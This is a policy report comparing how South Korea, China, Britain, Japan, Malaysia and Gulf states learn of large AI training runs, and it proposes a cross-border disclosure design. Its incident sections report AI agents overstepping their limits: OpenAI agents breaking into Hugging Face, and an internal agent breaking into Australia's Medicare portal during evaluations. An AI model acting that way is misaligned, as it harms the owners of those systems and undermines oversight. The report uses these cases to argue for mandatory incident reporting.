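The US government's guidance for exporters, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, lists the same three. The first, as the decree defines it, is a threshold of 10^26 cumulative operations, which matches the one in the revoked American order and is ten times the EU's. Some accounts misstate it as a speed. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives it as 10^26 operations per second. No machine comes close to that speed, which would take about 100 billion H100s.

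The second and third conditions make the Korean duty narrower than a plain compute threshold. In the EU, a model above 10^25 FLOP is covered unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. In South Korea, exceeding 10^26 FLOP is not enough by itself, and a developer can still argue that its system doesn't threaten fundamental rights on a large scale.

This probably explains a surprising statement by the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act. ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐* (2026) reports that Kim Kyung-man, the head of the ministry's AI policy office, told a briefing on 20 January that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the standard. By then, Epoch AI had estimated both Grok-3 and Grok 4 at well above 10^26 FLOP. Unless both estimates are far too high, Kim's answer must have depended on the other conditions. The world's leading models seem unlikely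 to fail the one about cutting-edge technology, which leaves the one about rights. Alternatively, the ministry may have counted only developers' own figures, not outsiders' estimates.

Kim described the duty as a precaution against much more powerful future systems, and said the ministry would weigh compute, the level of technology and other factors together. As of early December 2026, the ministry did not appear to have named any qualifying model.

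Companies complained about the standard from the first day. One industry source quoted in ZDNet Korea's *규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026) said that a model above 10^26 FLOP isn't necessarily dangerous, and another said that nobody knew how the government would judge the danger. The ministry replied that compute was only one aid to judgement. The extra conditions partly answer the first complaint but cause the second, because a developer can calculate its training compute but not whether an official will consider the effects on fundamental rights "widespread".

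### What a Korean developer has to submit

The Act applies to "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that build products on someone else's AI. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Act gives little detail on which company in a supply chain each duty falls on. The law firm reads the decree and the ministry's guidelines as placing the safety duty for large systems on the developer that trained the model.

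That developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It then submits the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The items the Act lists for submission do not include the amount of compute or the location of the chips, though the ministry would need a compute figure to know whether the duty applied.

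The Korean Act also does not require developers to give notice of a planned training run. ZDNet Korea reports that the safety duties begin during development, but a company has no results to submit until it has carried them out. The European Commission should learn of a 2 × 10^25 FLOP run before it starts, whereas the Korean ministry might not learn of a run ten times larger until the developer has assessed its risks.

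Compute providers have no duty either. In the official English list of the Act's articles, from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the only heading on data centres is about policy measures to promote them. No heading covers the confidentiality of companies' submissions, so any such protection would depend on the text of the articles and on other laws.

For foreign developers, the Act relies on a domestic representative. A company without an address or office in South Korea must appoint one if it meets any of these tests:

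- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of that year
- an earlier fine for disobeying an order under the Act

The representative's tasks include submitting the safety results, so the ministry would have someone in the country to ask about an American or Chinese model. But the criteria for which foreign companies must appoint a representative are based on commercial size, and a new laboratory can spend a great deal on training before it earns anything. A foreign start-up could raise $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run and still not have to appoint one.

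The Act's penalties are small. The ministry can order a company that breaks the safety duty to correct the violation, and the administrative fine for disobeying an order or failing to appoint a representative is at most 30 million won (about $20,000). For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the EU's limit of 3% of turnover would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum.

Even these fines are on hold. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, to 22 January 2027 or later, during which it would normally neither investigate nor fine companies except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. A lawyer's column in the Korean press, 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, reminds companies that their duties still apply while the sanctions are suspended. That is legally correct, but a ministry that doesn't investigate will have trouble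 learning of a developer that doesn't report.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that South Korean officials called the safety duty a world first. The EU already had comparable duties, but in January 2026 neither South Korea nor the EU was ready to punish violations.

IAPP argues that South Korea deliberately wrote the rules to cover as few companies as possible. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives this some support, reporting that the ministry said it designed the decree to put promoting AI first and to reduce the compliance burden.

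### Korean models and the threshold

South Korean developers are still far below 10^26 FLOP. SK Telecom's A.X K1 would have needed 50 times as much compute to reach it.

A state-backed project might come closer. On 23 October 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament about plans for a "frontier AI" with between 2 trillion and roughly 10 trillion parameters, as 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보*, reports. If the developer used 33 trillion training tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, reaching the threshold would require:

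10^26 ÷ (6 × 3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^11 active parameters

That is a quarter of the parameters in the smallest version of the plan and 5% in the largest. Kimi K2 activates only about 3% of its parameters for each token. At that share, even a model with 10 trillion parameters would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to qualify for the government's safety duty. The most ambitious model the South Korean government has proposed could therefore fall outside that duty. If it did qualify, the ministry promoting the project would also receive its safety results.

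Bae said the project began in April because of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and admitted that his government had no access to it. Article 32 would help little with that, because it entitles the ministry to see the results of a developer's risk work but not to use the model. South Korea is also seeking cooperation through agreements. On 17 June, its AI Safety Institute and OpenAI signed a memorandum on the safety of advanced and high-risk AI, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*.

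Parliament may widen the law. Members introduced nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. This power would resemble the Commission's power to designate a model below the EU's compute threshold, and it could cover an efficient but dangerous model that Article 32 leaves out. On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were with a committee and the other two were open for public comment.

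### What Chinese companies file

China has two overlapping filing procedures. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require a provider to file details of its algorithm online within ten working days of launching a service. These details include the provider's name, the type of algorithm, where the service uses it, and the company's own safety assessment. Rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require both a filing and a security assessment. In practice, a company completes this second filing before it opens a chatbot or image generator to the public.

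Both requirements apply to services that could influence the public, meaning those with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". In practice, this covers almost any chatbot open to everyone. A company that only does research, or uses a model internally, doesn't have to file under the generative AI rules.

China's filing for generative AI is mainly about content. Companies describe their training data and how they filter it, and they test the model with a bank of questions. A 2024 technical standard called for at least 2,000 questions, covering subjects such as threats to state power and discrimination. Regulators can learn from the filing whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers, but the procedure has no FLOP threshold.

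A company starts the filing at the internet regulator's office in its province, and the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, completes it. Apps that only call a model someone else has already filed need a simpler procedure, called registration, at the local office.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, gives the latest totals: 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration by 31 October. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives totals of 988 and 598 four months earlier, so filings rose by 26% and registrations by 60%.

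The public part of the register lists each service and its company. For instance, a September notice named three AI services that run on phones, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun (etnet, *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機*, 2026). Apps must also show users the name and number of the filed model they rely on. This could help trackers avoid counting a model twice, since two apps that display the same filing number use the same model.

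Chinese authorities enforce the filing rules. Most AI penalties nationwide have been for unsafe content or missing filings, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI regulation in 2025. In Shanghai, platforms and AI companies working under the regulator's direction had taken down more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents by June 2025.

### Services and training runs

The Chinese register lists the AI services the public can use and who is responsible for them. A government that wants to know who is training the largest models needs a different list, since each could include companies that the other leaves out.

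Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP, offers it as a chatbot and supplies it to 50 other companies for their apps. The register could gain one filing and 50 registrations from that single training run. A second company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it only to generate training data for its next model. Because the second company offers no public service, its run adds nothing to the register, although it used ten times as much compute.

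Registrations are a particularly bad guide to training, because the 224 that local offices completed in September and October could all have come from apps that call existing models. Filings are a somewhat better guide, but many must be for small models or modified versions of other developers' models. Epoch AI's chart appears to show about 169 Chinese models above 10^23 FLOP in September 2025. Even if each had its own filing, they would account for only about a seventh of the 1,245 filings. The five Chinese models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025 would account for 0.4%.

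The two lists leave out information about models such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An entry for a DeepSeek chatbot wouldn't give the parameter and token counts that outsiders need to calculate the model's training compute. It also wouldn't mention the specialist teacher models, because the company never offered them to the public.

An advantage of the register over compute thresholds is that it covers a small model with a hundred million users, which may do more to spread false information than a much larger one in a laboratory. That fits the Chinese government's concern with public opinion. Officials may also know far more than they publish, since they can ask DeepSeek directly about its training runs. But they would learn only what they chose to ask about, and nothing in the register would lead them to ask about a run they had never heard of.

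### New Chinese rules and official capacity figures

Recent Chinese rules have added duties, but none that depend on how much compute a developer uses. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, passed on 28 October 2025, has a separate article on AI that supports its development and calls for more attention to ethics and to monitoring risks. Under incident-reporting measures published in September 2025, ordinary network operators have four hours to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet regulator. Draft measures on research ethics from August 2025, described by Mondaq, would require expert review of some kinds of AI development, including systems that can steer public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems. Unlike the filing rules, these measures would cover research before release, but they select projects by purpose rather than size.

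The Chinese state also publishes totals for computing capacity. A report by the China Internet Network Information Center, a state institute, put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to UDN's *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026). An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic:

2.185 × 10^21 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents

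ChinaTalk's independent estimate for chips inside China was 1.8 million, close enough to the official total to suggest that the total is at least the right order of magnitude. But UDN's account doesn't give the number format for the official total, which would be equivalent to only 1.1 million if it was measured in 8-bit arithmetic. UDN also doesn't explain how the institute collected the data.

Local governments evidently gather such figures for their districts too. The authorities around Huawei's site at Horinger claim 146 exaflops for theirs, which would be nearly 7% of the national total. At 35% utilisation, all the country's chips together could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 hours, so the national total is far too coarse to show whether any one company has performed that many.

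### Britain and Japan

Britain does not require companies to report large training runs. The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but its AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

The UK government learns about these models largely through its AI Security Institute, which tests them by agreement with their developers, in some cases before release. Officials can learn more about what a model can do from these tests than from any compute figure. But the developer decides whether to give access, to which version and for how long. It has no legal duty to mention a model it does not want tested, and it faces no fine for refusing.

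British law requires notification of some AI company takeovers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must tell the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of AI work, and a deal that goes ahead without approval is void. This would probably apply to a buyer if Google sold DeepMind, but nobody would have to notify the government if DeepMind trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, because the requirement covers acquisitions and not training runs.

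Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, which can ask for documents, explanations and other help. The government can also investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance based on what it finds. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the Act contains no penalties for those that don't.

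This differs from a reporting duty because the government has to request the information. Under the American proposal, a developer planning a 10^26 FLOP run would have had to contact BIS. In Japan, an official would first have to suspect the run was happening, perhaps from a press release or Epoch AI's database, and then ask about it. Japan's system therefore depends on the same public evidence that independent trackers use. It may work well with large domestic companies that want good relations with the government, but a foreign developer with no office in Tokyo has much less reason to answer.

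### Malaysia and the Gulf

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needs a permit. The ministry relied on a general clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that requires exporters to give 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that goods outside the official control list will be misused.

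A chip that enters Malaysia legally and stays there doesn't trigger the rule. Even with a record of every export permit, the ministry might not know how many chips are in Johor, who rents them, or what they train. After the Gigabyte case, the trade minister had to ask Nvidia who its Malaysian buyers were. The rule also depends on exporters applying for permits, which smugglers don't do.

Exporters report to BIS under the American rule of November 2026, so the US government may end up with a better record of some Malaysian data centres than the Malaysian government has.

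The US government also receives information about chips in the Gulf. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. It made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which BIS was to oversee, but didn't say in its announcement what the companies had to report.

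These quantities are large enough to matter for training. If each chip were only twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, 35,000 of them at 35% utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 47 days. A report confirming that all 35,000 chips were still in Abu Dhabi would be useful evidence against smuggling, but it wouldn't show whether they had been used during those 47 days to train one very large model or to answer customers' questions.

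The conditions also apply to particular chips, not to Emirati developers in general, so if TII rented a foreign company's cluster again, G42's reports to BIS would not cover the training run.

### The systems compared

The table gives the position for each part of a reporting duty. The columns for Malaysia and the Gulf describe duties concerning chips.

| Part of the duty | South Korea | China | Britain | Japan | Malaysia | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
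|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | developers of the largest AI systems | providers of public AI services | developers that agree to testing | companies the government asks | chip exporters and shippers | G42 and Humain |
| Trigger | 10^26 FLOP, cutting-edge technology and broad effects on rights | possible influence on public opinion | an agreement | a government request | export or transit of American AI chips | approval to buy American chips |
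| When | after the risk work; no notice of planned runs | before public release for generative AI; within ten working days of launch for algorithms | as agreed | on request | before export; 30 days' notice under the general clause | terms not announced |
| Contents | results of risk work | algorithm, training data and content tests | access to the model | whatever the government asks for | details of the shipment | terms not announced |
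| Recipient | Ministry of Science and ICT | internet regulator, local and national | AI Security Institute | the government, including its AI strategy headquarters | trade ministry | US Commerce Department |
| Secrecy | no separate article in the Act | names of services published, most of the filing not | as agreed | no special regime for training data or compute | permits not published | US export-control law |
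| Failure to report | order to comply, then a fine of up to 30 million won; suspended until at least January 2027 | orders, fines or suspension of the service | none | none | fines or prison | loss of approval, export-control penalties |

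## What a disclosure system outside the United States would need

Outside the EU, a government that wants regular reports on large training runs would have to write most of the rules itself. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Public evidence leaves important training runs unseen.
2. A government needs to know about those runs before the developer releases the model.
3. It can't rely on another government's reports.
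4. Its own law can reach somebody who has the information.

All four are open to serious objections, and the replies help to show what kind of system a country should build.

### Testing the argument

Trackers probably find most large models once companies release them, but they can't list a model that nobody has announced. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Public evidence therefore arrives late, which is enough to support the first premise. The number of large models that never become public is unknown.

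Early notice is of little use to a government that can neither test a model nor delay its release, though such a government can still ask the developer for access, warn hospitals and power companies, or ask a better-equipped country for help. For an open-weight model, it has to act before release, because nobody can recall the parameters once people have copied them.

Unreleased models can also do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model repository, during an internal evaluation. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), one of the two models behind the agents was a powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

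Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily give Britain's AI Security Institute their recent leading models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. But the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents.

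The third premise is the weakest, because the EU's disclosure duty already covers foreign developers that sell there. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, thought it unlikely that large multinational companies would permanently avoid the EU market to escape the rules. If that is right, the European Commission should hear about most of the largest commercial models.

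But other governments have no general right to see those notifications. Smith and colleagues suggested that the United States require American companies to send their own government whatever they report to the EU. Britain or Japan could pass the same rule for companies operating there. It would add very little work for developers, since they would have already written the report.

A rule requiring companies to share copies of their EU disclosures would miss models that they keep to themselves or never offer in the EU. It would also stop working if the EU weakened its law, just as the American programme ended when President Trump revoked the order behind it. A country can reasonably borrow the EU's form and timetable, but it needs its own legal right to the information.

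Most countries would have difficulty applying disclosure rules to developers based abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop the majority of the most advanced models. A government can still place duties on companies that sell those models in its territory, or on data centres that developers rent there.

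Firms may respond to disclosure rules by moving. A developer that rents its chips can move its next training run fairly easily, so a rule that applied only to data centres would be easy to avoid. Moving a headquarters is harder, and giving up a large market is expensive. Small countries have less leverage over companies, and some are competing for their business. The *Office of AI* page from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes an office that is supposed to design the country's AI standards and "unlock AI training in Australia". An office with both jobs will be under pressure to keep reporting conditions light.

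### What reporting would cost

A national register would bring together secrets now spread among several companies. A thief or a foreign intelligence service would want to know who is training a large model, where, and how the company protects the parameters. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the risks of governing AI through compute, along with threats to privacy and excessive concentration of power. They propose safeguards such as excluding small-scale and non-AI computing and setting procedural limits on what officials can do.

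The best way to protect developers' confidential information is to collect less of it. To know that a training run is taking place, an authority needs a compute total and a location, but not the developer's code or training data. It could inspect security plans at the company's offices instead of keeping copies. The law should also exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests and punish officials who leak them.

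Publishing only national totals could still identify a company. If a country has one large developer, anyone who reads that "one run above 10^25 FLOP" is under way will know which company is responsible. The authority should therefore publish nothing about the run until the model is released.

Small developers also object that reporting takes time they can't spare. BIS's estimate for its American proposal works out to about 330 hours a year for each of 15 companies. If an hour of staff time costs $100, that is $33,000. At Heim and Koessler's price for computing, this would add about 0.5% to the compute cost of a 10^25 FLOP run, but nearly 5% to that of a 10^24 FLOP run. A one-page notice that takes a day to prepare would add only about 0.1% to the smaller run. This is a good reason to require only a short notice at 10^24 FLOP and a full report at 10^25.

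The remaining objection is that only four or five countries are known to host a developer of this size. A country without one would gain nothing from copying a duty that applies only to developers. It may still have data centres where foreign companies train models, or millions of people who use foreign models, but it would need different duties to cover them.

### Three kinds of country

The table shows a possible design for each kind of country. The thresholds are starting points based on the calculations below and in earlier sections.

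| Part of the duty | Country with large developers | Country with large data centres but few developers | Country that mainly uses foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | the developer | the data-centre operator, with a statement from its customer | the company offering the model, or its local representative |
| Threshold | short notice at 10^24 FLOP; full report at 10^25 | 5.6 million H100-hours for one customer in a year | 10^25 FLOP, or a very large number of users |
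| When | within two weeks of deciding on the run; for a full report, again before internal use and before release | on signing a contract that large, or when the customer's use reaches the threshold | at the same time as the EU notification, or otherwise before offering the model |
| What | compute and dates; a full report adds location, compute provider, security and test results | customer and its owners, amount of computing, dates, and whether the customer is training a model | a copy of reports made elsewhere, and an emergency contact |
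| To which body | an AI regulator with technical advisers | the body that licenses data centres or controls chip exports | the cybersecurity agency or AI safety institute |

South Korea, France and Britain belong in the first group, though France can rely on the Commission for most of this. The two thresholds would suit South Korea better than its current single threshold, because the government would at least get a short notice about a model like SK Telecom's A.X K1.

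The regulator should be separate from any ministry that pays for or promotes AI projects. The British committee also wants it to be separate from the AI Security Institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. That makes sense if the institute depends on good relations with the companies it tests, because an enforcement role could lead those companies to share less information with it.

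Malaysia is the clearest member of the second group. An operator there may not know what its customers are computing, but it knows how many chips they rent and for how long, because it sends them a bill. The threshold therefore has to be in chip-hours. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic and a high utilisation of 50%, a 10^25 FLOP run would take:

10^25 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 2.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 5.6 million H100-hours

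A customer would reach that total by running about 640 H100s all year, or 2,600 for 90 days. Counting over a full year prevents a customer from avoiding the duty by training more slowly on fewer chips. The calculation could still miss an efficient run in 8-bit arithmetic, which might need only half as many hours.

The threshold would also catch customers who only use their chips to answer users' questions, so the operator would have to ask all customers above it whether they were training a model and pass on the answers. There would be few to ask, because a site with 35,000 H100s running all year has enough chip-hours for at most 54 customers that large. The threshold is close to the roughly 760 H100s in the new American rule on remote access, so data centres that buy American chips already have a reason to record who rents that much computing and who owns the customer.

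Australia might join this group if it attracts more model training. A parliamentary committee there recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in the country only if they give security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's final report also proposes a licence for facilities such as large data centres. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the licence would cover power, water and location, and the committee left open who would need one and who would issue it. Such a licence could easily also require operators to report their largest customers.

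Australia is mainly in the third group for now, along with most other countries. These governments have the least leverage, so they should ask for the least information. A copy of the EU notification would give them a model's approximate size and a contact. Heim and Koessler's suggestion of combining compute with user numbers is especially useful for them, because a smaller model that a fifth of the population relies on may matter more to the country than the largest one in the world. If a company refuses to report, the government can at least decline to buy its products.

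The Australian committee also suggests that companies that train models abroad could meet Australia's requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. This would spare a small country from examining every model itself.

### Updating the threshold and agreeing how to count

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a fixed threshold over time, and cheaper chips are a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack.

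Having two thresholds makes this easier, because they can move separately. The lower one is there to keep the government informed, so the regulator should lower it as algorithms improve, provided the notice stays short. The upper one triggers more work, so the regulator should raise it if testing shows that models just above it pose little danger.

The size of the adjustment depends on how fast algorithms improve. At the rate found in earlier research, equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP model after one year with:

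10^24 ÷ 2^(12/9) ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

Cutting the threshold by 60% every year would soon bring in many small developers, so the regulator shouldn't apply the formula automatically. It could instead review the threshold once a year, explain its decision publicly, and change the number by regulation, without a new Act.

Countries would also need a common method of counting compute. Heim and Koessler recommend following guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and argue that the finer details are not critical because the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That is true for models far above a threshold, but the details matter more for models near one, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training compute is 3% below the EU's.

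Full agreement on which compute to include would take years, because the disagreements are partly about policy. It would be simpler for every developer to report separate figures for pre-training, later training, synthetic data, and any teacher models. Each authority could then add up the figures that its own law includes. A developer would do the accounting once and send the same figures to every country. For each figure, the developer would need to state the method used and whether it calculated the figure before training or from its logs afterwards.

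A shared form would also help if China adopted a compute threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, an early draft of a Chinese AI law used training compute as one criterion for identifying "critical AI". China and the EU could use the same form without agreeing on which models are dangerous.

### People to read the reports

A disclosure system needs officials who can tell when a report doesn't make sense. If a company says it trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens using 10^24 FLOP, an official should see within minutes that the compute figure is about a twelfth of what it should be. The official needs a little technical knowledge and the authority to call the company.

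A country with two or three large developers could probably have a handful of people read their reports, including an engineer who has worked on large training runs, someone who understands data-centre contracts, and a lawyer. Testing the models takes many more people, and smaller countries will have to rely on foreign institutes for much of this work.

Hiring even a few experts may be difficult, since AI companies want the same people and pay them more. When Australia announced plans for a new AI regulator, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified evaluators and how anyone would know they could do the job (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The British committee warns that the government can't manage AI safety unless it assembles people with the right skills.

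### A model that crosses several borders

Suppose a firm based in country A decides on 1 March to train a model with 60 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The firm rents 4,000 H100s in country B from an American cloud company. At 35% utilisation, the training run takes about 90 days, from 1 April to the end of June. The firm plans to sell the model in the EU from September.

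Under current law, the firm has to notify the Commission by 15 March, because it already expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP and intends to sell in the EU. It doesn't have to mention country B or the cloud company in the notification.

Even that depends on how many tokens the firm plans to use. If it had planned to use 27 trillion, its estimate would have been 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and it would not have had to notify anyone. If it had then decided in June to add three trillion more, the Commission would have learned of the model only when training was nearly over.

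Country A's government would probably learn nothing directly. If A is South Korea, the run is far below the threshold. If A is Britain, the firm has no duty to report the run. If A is Japan, an official would have to ask about it. If A is China, the firm would have to file details of any public chatbot it launched there, but the filing would not be about the training run.

Country B's government would not learn of the run either if its rules resemble Malaysia's. The US government might have a record of the chips, because exporters have to report some shipments to American-owned data centres abroad. It would learn more if the firm were Chinese, because the chips would then need a licence. The 4,000 H100s come to about 63 million on the scale used in American export controls, more than five times the limit for Chinese customers. The licence would concern the customer and the computing it rented.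 No American federal rule in force would require the cloud company to report the training run, and California's threshold for frontier developers is ten times higher.

| Authority | What it hears under present law | What it would hear under the design |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | compute estimate, by 15 March | the same |
| Country A | in most cases, nothing | compute, dates, location and cloud company, by 15 March; test results before release |
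| Country B | nothing about the run | customer, owners and amount of computing when the contract is signed |
| United States | at most, information about the chips and a restricted customer | the same |
| Another country where the firm later sells the model | in most cases, nothing | a copy of the EU notification, before the sale |

Under the design, country A would get its report from the developer and country B from the operator. The run uses about 8.7 million H100-hours, well above the 5.6 million threshold in the table of duties, so the operator would have to report its customer even if the developer said nothing.

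The design would make the most difference if the firm kept the model for its own use and never sold it in the EU. At present, the firm could complete the training run without telling any government. Under the design, A and B would both still know about the run.

The same overlap makes relocation less attractive. If the firm moved its headquarters to a country with no reporting duty, the operator in B would still report it. If the firm trained elsewhere, it would still have to notify A. To avoid every report, it would need its headquarters, data centre and customers all to be in countries without such a duty. Some firms might manage that, particularly with state support, but it would limit where they could buy computing and sell their product.

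### Why incidents need a separate duty

A government can learn from production reports that someone is training a large model, but not when a model has caused harm, as a case in Australia shows.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, early on 19 June, Australian time.

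The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

The notification was slow at every stage. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* notes that the company wrote to an inbox normally used by researchers reporting possible vulnerabilities. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not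 hear about it for nine days.

| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI documented it | up to 54 days | better monitoring of agents |
| Documentation until OpenAI told the agency | at least 29 days | a legal deadline |
| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days | a staffed emergency contact and rules for passing on reports |

Counted from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline like the one in New York's coming law would have required a report by 15 August, and California's 15-day limit would have required one by 27 August. Neither would have helped during the first 54 days, because the company hadn't yet noticed the breach.

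A compute report would not have revealed the breach. If OpenAI had sent Australia the exact training compute of the model behind the agent, officials would have known that a large model existed but would have had no reason to look at the Medicare portal on 19 June. A production register might have helped a little with what happened next, since a registered developer could have a named contact in the government and wouldn't need to use a public inbox.

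The duty to report planned training runs and the duty to report break-ins should have different triggers and deadlines. A developer can report a planned run two weeks after deciding on it, and officials can read the report during office hours. A report of a break-in should go within hours or days to a cybersecurity agency that is open at night, and to the government of the country where the break-in happened. Using one form for both would either overwhelm emergency staff with routine paperwork or leave urgent reports waiting in a queue.

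Incident reports and compute reports also need different rules on how officials can use the information. Companies may hide an incident or near miss if reporting it leads straight to a fine. The Australian committee recommended that regulators not use information from certain mandatory incident reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. That protection is sensible for incidents, but it should not cover a company that reports a false compute figure, because accuracy is the whole purpose of a compute report.

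Australia's government accepted much of this after the breach. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it would require frontier AI companies to report incidents "rapidly", maintain security controls and allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator to enforce the rules. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had told the parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, none of which would require companies to tell the government about a planned training run.

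Britain is moving in a similar direction. Its parliamentary committee called for mandatory incident reporting and for controls on training and internal use. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed requiring developers to disclose risks and report incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. As of early December, neither country had turned its proposals into law.

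Australia has also not decided what counts as a frontier AI company, and Piper Alderman mentions a compute threshold as one possibility. A threshold would be reasonable for production reports but risky for incident reports. An agent built on a smaller model, such as one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, can also break into a badly protected website, and the agency that runs the website needs to know just as quickly.

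## How reports could be checked and shared between governments

In all the compute-based reporting systems described so far, developers calculate their own training compute. An authority that receives a report would want to know whether the figure is accurate and whether the developer left out other qualifying runs. A second government that hears about the run only from the first also has to decide whether to believe that government.

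Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys 20 technical methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement and finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has an independent technical check on reported compute. Britain doesn't collect compute reports at all. Ansari also says the revoked American order showed that reporting by cloud companies is feasible, but the rule for those companies never took effect.

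### Comparing a report with other records

Take the firm from the earlier example, which is based in country A and rents 4,000 H100s in country B. It reports a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the data-centre operator's bill shows 8.7 million chip-hours. At full speed, those chips could have performed:

8,700,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (0.99 × 10^15) FLOP/s ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

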